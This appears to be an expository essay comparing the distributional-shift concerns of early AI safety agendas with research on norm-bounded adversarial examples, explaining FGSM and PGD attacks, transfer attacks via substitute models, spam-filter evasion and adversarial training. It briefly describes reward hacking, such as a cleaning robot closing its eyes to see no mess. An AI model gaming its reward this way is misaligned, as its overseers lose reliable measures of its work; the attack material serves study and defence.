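# Robustness in early AI safety agendas and in research on norm-bounded adversarial examples

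## Two meanings of robustness

In machine learning, a system is robust if it keeps working when its circumstances change, but researchers differ over which changes they mean. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, observe that the word's meaning varies between research communities and that several influential textbooks leave it out of their indexes. They treat robustness as a relation in which one thing, usually a model's performance in use, stays stable to within some tolerance while something else varies over some range. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range.

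Two such ranges matter for the history of AI safety. Between 2015 and 2017, people who listed AI safety problems worried about differences between a system's training data and the world in which it is later used. In the same years, researchers in a fast-growing part of machine learning studied tiny, deliberately harmful changes to single inputs, with a mathematical limit on their size. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) divides the technical literature into roughly the same two branches, natural and adversarial.

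### Learning from examples

Most of the work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, together denoted θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) is low when the classifier confidently gives the correct label y and high when it confidently gives a wrong one. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on examples with known labels.

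The developer wants low loss on new inputs too, and that depends on where the new inputs come from. A distribution is a source that yields some pairs of input and label often and others rarely. If the training data come from a distribution p₀, the expected loss, or risk, is

$$R_{p_0}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where the symbol E stands for the average over pairs drawn from that source. Developers estimate this number by holding some examples back from training as a test set. The estimate is a fair guide to performance in use only if the inputs in use come from p₀ as well.

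Models often fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes photographing an apple in a mesh bag with his phone. A state-of-the-art vision model returned only one tag for the picture, "material". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a plainer example in a brief. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white images will probably manage in colour, but it cannot label a fish if its training data included none. CSET adds that people cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model.

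### An unknown distribution

One of the safety lists put this first problem into symbols. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a developer who trains a model on p₀ and deploys it on a possibly different distribution p∗, with plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p∗. The model should often perform well on p∗. When it performs badly, it should produce some sign of this, so that it can fall back on cautious actions or a person can step in. As a formula:

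$$\text{from data on } p_0:\quad R_{p^*}(\theta)\ \text{is small, or the model signals that it is large.}$$

The difficulty is that the formula does not specify p∗, so any method has to make an assumption about it. A common one is covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same, or p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x). A developer who can model both sets of inputs can then weight each training example by the ratio p∗(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The weights become very unstable unless the two distributions are close. Amodei and colleagues also raise an objection that seems more serious for safety, which is that nobody can test the assumption without labels from p∗, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

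*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise treatment of the second half of the formula, the warning. It allows any test distribution, including one that an adversary picks. No classifier that must always answer can guarantee accuracy in this setting, because some test inputs may lie so far from the training data that nothing determines their labels, and an adversary who finds one mistake can submit it repeatedly. The paper therefore lets the classifier abstain. It requires that, with high probability, the sum of two quantities be small: how often the classifier abstains on inputs from the training distribution, and how often it answers wrongly on inputs from the test distribution. The first quantity rules out the useless solution of always abstaining, a point that *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also makes. Abstentions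 on the test distribution have no fixed limit, and where the two distributions do not overlap, the classifier may abstain on every input. The algorithm needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain, and the guarantee holds only if the rule that connects inputs to labels does not change.

### A small change chosen by an opponent

The second problem has a standard form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out and traced back to the statistician Abraham Wald. An opponent takes an input x and adds a change δ, picking from the permitted changes the one that raises the loss most. The developer picks θ to keep the resulting loss low:

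$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The formula combines an average case with a worst case. It averages over ordinary inputs from p₀, and for each of them it takes the worst permitted change. (Finding that worst change for a neural network is a hard problem in its own right, and a family of attack algorithms grew up around it.)

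The Lp norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change δ. It is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute pixel changes, each raised to the power p. With p = 2, this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels changed. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, or 8/255 (about 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 1.

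The choice of norm matters because the label y in the formula stays fixed while the input moves, so the limit must exclude changes that alter the right answer. Goodfellow illustrates this with handwritten digits. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel is still a 4, although the noise has an L2 length of 4.8. A particular 4 and a particular 9 in the same data are only 2.83 apart, so an L2 limit that allows the noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into the other. Under L∞ the noise measures 0.3 and the change of digit measures 1.0, so a limit between those values allows the noise but excludes the change of digit.

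Once p₀, the norm and ε are fixed, the formula fully specifies the permitted changes. Different laboratories can then compare robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest permitted change anyone can find. This measure excludes changes beyond the limit.

Requiring stability around every realistic image, instead of only around the images in the data, does not solve this problem either. Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that if any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a continuous series of realistic images, only a classifier that gives them all the same label can meet this requirement. The series can be divided into steps smaller than ε, and the label cannot change at any step, so the first and last images must share a label.

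The second problem can be seen as a special case of the first, because the worst-case average in the formula is the highest risk over all distributions p∗ reachable by moving each input from p₀ by at most ε. Hornischer similarly follows a common usage that treats robustness as immunity to distributional shift and adversarial attacks as synthetic shifts. This description is accurate, but it can suggest that progress on the special case is progress on the general one. Two small calculations show how much the two kinds of progress can differ.

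### Two classifiers that fail in opposite ways

In AI folklore, an army trained a network to tell American tanks from Russian ones and later found that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions and concludes that the event probably never happened. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, the machine was just measuring the total light in the scene, which would make it easy to analyse.

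Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every photograph of an American tank is sunny, with a mean brightness of 0.8, and every photograph of a Russian tank is cloudy, with a mean brightness of 0.2. The classifier computes the mean brightness and labels a photograph "American" if the mean is above 0.5. It makes no errors on test photographs from the same source.

An attacker may now change each pixel by at most ε. This moves the mean by at most ε, which happens when every pixel changes by ε in the same direction. Both 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.3 away from the threshold, so no L∞ change below 0.3 can flip an answer. The usual budget of 8/255 is nearly ten times smaller, and at that budget the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%.

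The next photographs show American tanks under cloud and Russian tanks in the sun, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. The new images lie exactly as far from the threshold as the old ones did, so a confidence score based on that distance would be just as high and would not flag the errors.

Reweighting does not help here, even though the covariate shift assumption holds (a tank's type does not depend on the weather). None of the training photographs could occur in the new setting, so every weight is zero. Abstention is more promising. The main algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues looks for a second rule that agrees with the classifier on the training data and disagrees with it on the new inputs, and abstains wherever the two conflict. If the candidate rules include one based on the shape of the turret, that rule agrees with the brightness rule on every training photograph and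 disagrees with it on every new one, so the system would correctly abstain on the whole batch.

The example is artificial, but *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyzes a similar mechanism in a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. When the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones, training against L∞ attacks makes the model rely more on the spurious features, because perturbations large enough to corrupt the core features are too small to disturb the spurious ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that L∞ perturbations can instead reduce this reliance when the spurious correlation is only moderately strong.

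The opposite failure can occur in a classifier that multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the total. If the weights pick up many faint cues to the shape of the tank, and every photograph, in sun or cloud, falls on the correct side of zero by 0.8, then reversing the weather would cause no errors.

An attacker now shifts each input value by 0.01, always in the direction that reduces the margin. Each shift moves the total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand of them move it by 1.0. The margin of 0.8 becomes −0.2 and the answer flips. This happens on every photograph, even though a shift of 0.01 is only about a third of the usual budget. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.03, so a test with random noise would miss the weakness.

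In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that, with n weights of average size m, an L∞ change of ε can move the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays just as small. In their test on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, allowing changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

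The brightness classifier is also linear, so the two can be compared exactly. For any linear classifier, the smallest L∞ change that flips an answer is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This is 0.3/1, or 0.3, for brightness and 0.8/100, or 0.008, for the faint cues. The ratio does not depend on whether the weights track tanks or weather.

### What counts as an adversarial example

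The two problems were easier to confuse because the term "adversarial examples" had both a narrow and a broad sense. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for test images with an imperceptible, non-random perturbation that changes a network's prediction. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues also used this narrow sense, applying the term to dataset images with small, worst-case changes. By February 2017, a broad sense had appeared. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with no limit on the size of the change, and presents them as a concrete problem in AI safety.

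Ian Goodfellow contributed to all three texts and says he coined the term. In 2018 he acknowledged that the community had no standard definition and argued for the broad definition. The apple in the mesh bag qualifies under that definition because he was looking for a setting that would fool the model. A failed attempt also qualifies, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

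The narrow sense of "adversarial example" corresponds to the second formula. The broad sense also covers much of the first, because an attacker who can submit any input effectively chooses p∗. The brightness classifier has no adversarial examples in the narrow sense at the usual perturbation budget, but a photograph of an American tank deliberately taken on a dull day is one in the broad sense.

After 2013, researchers nevertheless used the second formula to measure results in much of the work called robustness, while the problems on the safety lists were closer to the first. How did one word come to cover both problems, and what did safety research lose as a result?

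## What the safety problem lists of 2015 to 2017 asked for

Between January 2015 and November 2017, researchers at universities, AI companies and a non-profit institute published four lists of open problems in AI safety. All four include the problem of a system that meets conditions its designers did not foresee. Three mention adversarial examples, each time under some other problem, and none includes the goal of building classifiers that withstand every input change below a fixed size ε.

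### When the designer's assumptions are false

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the first list. An early version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), dates from January 2015. The text became the basis of an open letter that over 8,000 people signed. In the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) use "robust" very broadly, to mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

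"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) divides the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has a formally stated property. Validity means making sure a system with that property does not also do things nobody wanted. Security means preventing manipulation by unauthorised people, and control means making sure people can correct a system once it is running.

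The problem that later lists call distributional shift falls under validity. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Russell and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the theorem and still do harm, because the assumption φ may be false in the real world or the requirement ψ may be the wrong one. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. A false φ is the more relevant failure here, because a test-set score depends on the assumption that the inputs in use come from p₀. The tank classifier that relies on brightness fails because that assumption is false.

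Russell and colleagues ask how learned versions of human concepts in very capable systems will carry over to "radically new contexts", and they note that little work exists on the subject. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a companion document from the Future of Life Institute, lists this topic as the reliable generalisation of concepts.

Their passages on security are mostly about ordinary software. They discuss flaws like the Heartbleed bug, the use of machine learning to detect intrusions and, in the long run, "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly outside them. They do not mention adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues had described in 2013.

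### Five kinds of accident

Amodei and colleagues published a list in June 2016 that covers only accidents, which they define as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They sort their five problems by what went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects and reward hacking. The right objective may take too many resources to check often, a problem they call scalable oversight. A system with the right objective may still do harm because it is still learning, or because it learned from too little data or the wrong data. Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift belong to this last group.

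Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their running example. The robot might ruin an office with harsh cleaning agents that worked well on factory floors. It might also wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before. They are particularly concerned about errors that a system makes with high confidence, because then nothing prompts a person to step in. For instance, an agent in charge of a power grid might wrongly conclude that a region is short of electricity and overload the grid to supply it.

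### Remedies for distributional shift

The remedies discussed in these lists differ mainly in what the developer has to assume. Importance weighting by p∗(x)/p₀(x) relies on the covariate shift assumption, and even when that holds, it can waste nearly all of the data.

Suppose that the robot's developer has 10,000 labelled photographs of offices, that 1% of them show a pet, and that pets will appear half the time where the robot is to work. Each of the 100 pet photographs gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. Statisticians measure the cost of such uneven weights by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

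$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{100\times 50^2+9{,}900\times 0.505^2}\approx 396.$$

So the 10,000 photographs have an effective sample size of about 396. If the set had only one pet photograph, its weight would be 5,000 and the effective sample size would be about 4. If it had none, the method would fail, because there would be no pet photographs to weight and the estimate would describe only offices without pets.

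Weights become unnecessary if the developer's family of models contains the true rule. One model is then best under both distributions, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from limited data. Large neural networks make this assumption more plausible, but Amodei and colleagues point out that nature is often more complicated than the family of models. With finite data, even a developer who considered every possible computer program could choose only among the fairly short ones. Developers can instead assume that the mix of labels changes while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. This is easier to test because it also concerns the inputs, which they can see, but methods that model the inputs can perform very poorly when the model is wrong.

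A partially specified model needs fewer assumptions. Let y be the time a room takes to clean and let x list the room's measurements. The developer assumes only that

$$y=\langle w^*,x\rangle+v,\qquad \mathbb{E}[v\mid x]=0,$$

where the first term is a weighted sum of the measurements and v stands for everything they leave out. The leftover v may vary more in some rooms than in others, provided that it averages zero for every x. This is enough to find the weights w∗, and they give the smallest squared error however the mix of rooms changes. Econometricians have developed a large set of tools along these lines. The assumption must still hold for rooms unlike those in the data, so if very large halls take disproportionately long, the prediction will fail there. Amodei and colleagues leave open whether such models can handle anything as complex as modern machine learning applications.

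Unsupervised risk estimation has a more modest aim, which is to estimate from unlabelled inputs how often a model errs. This can work even when the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, because a high estimate is then the correct result. It does need some assumption about the errors, for example that several models err independently of one another. Take three classifiers that choose between two labels, with unknown accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. If their errors are independent, the rate gᵢⱼ at which classifiers i and j agree satisfies

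$$2g_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Measuring agreement requires no labels, and the three pairs give three equations for the three accuracies, provided that the classifiers do better than chance. If every pair agrees on 82% of inputs, each classifier is right 90% of the time. If agreement falls to 58% in a new building, accuracy has fallen to 70%. The method assumes that the classifiers make independent errors. Three tank classifiers that all rely on brightness agree on every photograph, so the formula puts their accuracy at 100% even if they are always wrong.

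Developers can also train a model on many distributions and hope that if it copes with all of them, it will cope with a new one. One of the paper's authors had found that this worked in speech recognition. Because it isn't guaranteed to work, Amodei and colleagues want developers to stress-test such models on data substantially different from any of the training sets. They still want the models to detect inputs that are too unfamiliar.

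After detection, the system can ask a person, but if its output is complicated it may not be clear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. It can also switch to a cautious policy or, if it is an agent, gather information. For example, a robot that cannot make out speech in a noisy room can move closer to the speaker, and one that is unsure about a chemical reaction can try it first in a controlled setting. Amodei and colleagues thought this subject was mostly unexplored. The min-max formula for norm-bounded perturbations allows none of these responses, because the classifier must return a label for every input.

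### Learning without disasters

Gathering information can be dangerous. Safe exploration concerns this problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The agent has to try some actions whose results it cannot predict. Common methods choose these actions at random or treat untried ones as promising, regardless of danger. In a video game, a bad action may only lose points, but a robot helicopter may crash. Engineers often add a fixed rule, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if the engineers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

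Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" problem on their list. One group of existing methods they describe, risk-sensitive criteria, changes what the agent maximises. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 100 points in the remaining case. The second action has the higher average, 10.88, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses it. An agent that maximises its worst outcome, or has a large enough penalty for variance, chooses the first. As of 2016, nobody had tested these methods with deep neural networks. They also require some estimate of the rare loss, which an agent that has never tried the action may not have.

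Bounded exploration limits where the agent may experiment. If the developer knows that even the worst action in some region does little harm, or harm that can be undone, the agent can act freely there. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it.

Trusted-policy oversight requires a model of the environment and a controller that engineers already trust. The agent may take an action only if the controller could recover from the result, so a dive is acceptable as long as the controller can still pull out of it. The method depends on the accuracy of the model, which may be wrong in situations that its training data did not cover, so safe exploration can run into distributional shift again.

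People could instead check the agent's exploratory moves, but it may need to make too many, or make them too quickly, for people to review. The agent would also have to judge which moves are risky enough to need approval, and it would need something safe to do while it waits. Expert demonstrations and practice in simulators can reduce the amount of real exploration, although Amodei and colleagues expect that some will probably always be necessary.

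### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in July 2016 by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set a stricter standard. MIRI is a non-profit that studies safety problems in very advanced AI. The researchers wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes at all after a certain period, since in some settings a single mistake could be catastrophic.

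The first of Taylor and colleagues' eight topics is inductive ambiguity identification, training a system to detect cases where its data leave the right answer open and to ask a person about them. For example, a tank classifier would recognise that its data contain no examples of one type of tank in one type of weather. Taylor and colleagues consider the underlying technical challenge the same as in distributional shift, and MIRI's announcement of the list, *New paper*, pairs the two topics in a chart.

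Existing methods did not meet the standard. Conformal prediction, for instance, returns a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but only under an assumption almost as strong as that new data come from the same source as the old. A Bayesian classifier, which maintains a probability distribution over its parameters, could assign low confidence to its label for a tank in unfamiliar weather, but only if it already had a variable for how much the light matters.

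*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had proposed a framework that came closer, called KWIK learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk by Jessica Taylor, presents it as a game. The true rule h∗ belongs to a known set of candidates H. In each round the learner receives an input xᵢ and either predicts the answer or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know". If a prediction differs from h∗(xᵢ) by more than ε, the learner loses at once. (This ε is an error in the answer and is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes.) After outputting ⊥, the learner sees a label for that input. The aim is never to lose and to output ⊥ only a limited number of times.

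The learner keeps every rule in H that fits the labels so far. It answers when all of these rules agree, and otherwise it outputs ⊥ and a person supplies the label. If H contains N rules and the labels are free of noise, each of these supplied labels eliminates at least one rule, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most N − 1 times. Suppose H consists of one rule based on brightness and one based on turret shape. Both fit the original tank photographs, but they disagree on the first photograph that shows one type of tank in the other type's weather. The learner outputs ⊥, receives the label, and discards the brightness rule.

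Sets of linear rules with few inputs are also manageable. With exact labels, a linear rule on n inputs takes at most n questions to learn, since each question supplies an independent equation. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel, could require up to 3,072 questions. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of rules like these, and Taylor and colleagues listed extending them to neural networks as an open problem.

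Forbidding mistakes can also force a learner to ask many more questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) places KWIK at one end of a scale and learners that must always answer at the other. With 1,000 candidate rules and noise-free yes-or-no labels, a learner that always gives the majority answer makes at most 9 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask 999 questions.

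A more basic difficulty is that the true rule has to be in H. If every candidate depends on brightness, they can all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it without asking for a label. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of KWIK that relaxes this requirement, but even for linear rules, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Tests in small worlds

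Amodei and colleagues had proposed a suite of toy environments for safe exploration. Leike, Martic and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, built a suite covering eight safety problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the agent normally loses one point for each step. In several of the environments, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal.

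Leike and colleagues score each agent with a reward function R, which gives the points the agent receives, and a hidden performance function R∗, which measures what the designers want. They call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. In a robustness problem, the agent has the right objective, but some other difficulty gets in its way. Their robustness problems are distributional shift, safe exploration, adversaries and self-modification. They trained two recent deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment.

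To test distributional shift, Leike and colleagues trained the agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then tested them with the bridge moved up or down by one cell. A2C averaged −78.5 points and Rainbow −72.5, both worse than the −50 an agent would score for reaching the goal on its hundredth and last step. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Leike and colleagues trained on a single layout because training on many would have made the test much less of a shift. They suggest that an agent could either sense the lava and steer around it as it moves, or choose the route that stays furthest from the lava in the training layout, which leaves a margin for changes it cannot see.

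In the safe exploration test, a robot on an island breaks if it enters the water. At every step, it receives its distance from the water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. They did not use the distance because neither algorithm had a mechanism for using it as a constraint.

In the self-modification test, the agent can earn 5 extra points by drinking whisky, after which most of its moves are random. The standard version of Rainbow drank it. A variant that learns from the actions it takes, rather than the best ones it could have taken, learned to walk around the whisky. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses five of the gridworlds, reports that in this one the detour earns 44 points and the direct path through the whisky typically earns about 1.

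Despite these failures, Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems should have a higher priority in safety research. They argue that a more robust agent will probably earn more reward, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, whereas a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This is plausible for problems that the agent meets often during training and can survive. It is less convincing for their lava world, where the agent never sees the moved bridge in training and so earns nothing by preparing for it. On the island, the incentive eventually worked, but a real robot would have broken more than 100 times first.

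### Where adversarial examples appeared

Amodei and colleagues discuss adversarial examples under reward hacking. If a robot earns reward for a clean office and a neural network measures cleanliness, the network may give a high score to an office that is not clean. The robot's own search for reward can lead it to such states without an outside attacker. "Counterexample resistance", which includes adversarial training, is one of ten countermeasures the paper lists for reward hacking. The authors warn that it can address only some cases. For example, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and a more resistant image classifier would not help, since the robot really does see no mess.

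Amodei and colleagues mention outside attackers near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", under "security". They list security with privacy, fairness and other related problems outside the five that the paper focuses on. One paper they cite there describes practical attacks with adversarial examples. Their section on distributional shift does not mention adversarial examples.

Taylor and colleagues raise adversarial examples in their discussion of conservative concepts. Suppose developers train a classifier on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then tell the system to make whatever the classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver. The result may be a tiny screwdriver or something stranger, because the 10,000 other objects did not include such cases. Taylor and colleagues cite the adversarial examples of Goodfellow and colleagues as evidence that classifiers have this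 weakness. They want a concept that excludes odd cases but is not so narrow that only the original 10,000 screwdrivers qualify. MIRI compares this with ambiguity identification, using the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and must decide whether to cook the cat. An ambiguity-identifying robot would ask whether cats are food, while a conservative one would assume they are not.

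Taylor and colleagues did not think adversarial training had solved the problem. People may find it hard to label very odd objects correctly, and networks trained on many adversarial examples are still fooled by others. A second network could reject any object it can distinguish from a real screwdriver, but it might then reject everything the system can make, perhaps because the system lacks paint of exactly the right shade.

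The talk on MIRI's agenda illustrates edge cases with a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon, with 99% confidence, after a tiny change, and with sandwiches that are extremely small, extremely large or toxic. These are different kinds of failure. The altered panda picture is almost identical to an ordinary photograph, but an enormous sandwich may be unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier that is stable under small changes to every training image could still accept it.

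Taylor and colleagues also hoped that adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that face opponents, would help with ambiguity identification. Once an army uses a tank classifier, the enemy may disguise its tanks, much as spammers change their messages to get past spam filters. The classifier then sees data unlike its training data, and the usual guarantees no longer hold. The enemy has no reason to keep the disguise small.

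Leike and colleagues include adversaries among their robustness problems. In their test, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and places the reward in the other one, so the agent has to choose unpredictably. A2C learned to do this almost optimally, while Rainbow relied on its random exploratory moves and did poorly once training had made these rare. The paper's discussion of related research gives adversarial examples two sentences. The opponent moves the reward but doesn't alter the agent's observations, so an agent that withstood every small perturbation of its inputs could still choose the wrong box.

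## How small perturbations became a research field, 2013 to 2018

The safety lists contain a few sentences each on adversarial examples, while other researchers built a field around them in the same years. That field has its roots in computer security. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its beginning to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter and still leave it readable. A spammer who knows how much weight the filter gives each word can start with the words that count most, misspelling the incriminating ones and adding words that are common in ordinary mail. Defenders then tried to spread the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

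In this early work, attackers were limited to changes that still served their purpose. A spam message has to stay readable, and a malicious program has to keep working, although the program's author can add instructions that never run.

In 2013, Biggio and others evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by using the gradient of a classifier's score, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each input value. An attacker without access to the classifier could train a substitute on similar data, and attacks on the substitute usually worked on the original too. Some researchers had hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. The same year, the designers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear version, and they thought the nonlinearity itself was protecting the detector.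 Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was one suited to linear classifiers.

### The surprise of 2013

Szegedy and his co-authors arrived at much the same attack by accident. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to find out what image classifiers had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would give an image a different label. They expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves

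$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where f is the classifier and the last condition keeps all m pixel values valid. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they used a standard optimiser that trades the size of the change against the loss on the wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported almost invisible changes that caused misclassification for every image tested. Such changes made AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, label a range of images "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

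Random noise had a much weaker effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to make handwritten digits barely readable to people, a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen to fool the network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The altered images also fooled other networks, so the errors were not just quirks of a single training run. Among six small digit classifiers, images made to fool one caused error rates of 2% to 87% in the others, and some images fooled networks that shared no training data with the original.

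Goodfellow adds that people noticed adversarial examples in 2013 partly because machine learning was just reaching human-level scores on several benchmarks. Before that, mistakes were normal, and most researchers would not have been interested in one more way to cause them.

### From one step to many

The original search was slow. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, needs only one gradient computation. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. For small changes,

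$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i g_i.$$

If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack is therefore

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Suppose three pixels have slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.25. The attack brightens the first and third by 0.25, darkens the second by 0.25, and raises the estimated loss by 0.25 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.65. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 raised one neural network's error rate to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

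Goodfellow and colleagues had derived the method from the idea that neural networks are too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this idea directly and found that networks were more nonlinear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The attack works, but the theory behind it seems at least incomplete.

A fast attack also made adversarial training practical. At each training step, the developer generates altered images against the current network and trains on them along with the ordinary images. Adversarial training reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate above 86%.

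The network resisted the attack it had trained on, but attacks that used more computation still fooled it. Mądry and colleagues saw the same result in 2017 at larger values of ε. A one-step attack produces such a limited set of altered images that the network can learn to recognise them, and it then has no resistance to stronger attacks.

Their solution was to train on a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

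$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here Π returns any pixel that has passed the limit to the nearest allowed value. With a limit of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 97 and the gradient always points towards a brighter value, five steps of 2 bring it to 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so Π sets it to 108. In practice the gradient can change sign along the way, which is why many small steps find images with a higher loss than a single large step does.

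PGD approximates the inner maximum of the min-max formula, and training then updates θ using the images PGD finds. With seven attack steps, each training update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They trained one network for MNIST, with ε set to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one for CIFAR-10, with ε set to 8/255. The attacks in this table had full access to the networks.

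| Data and L∞ limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under the one-step attack | Under the strongest PGD attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

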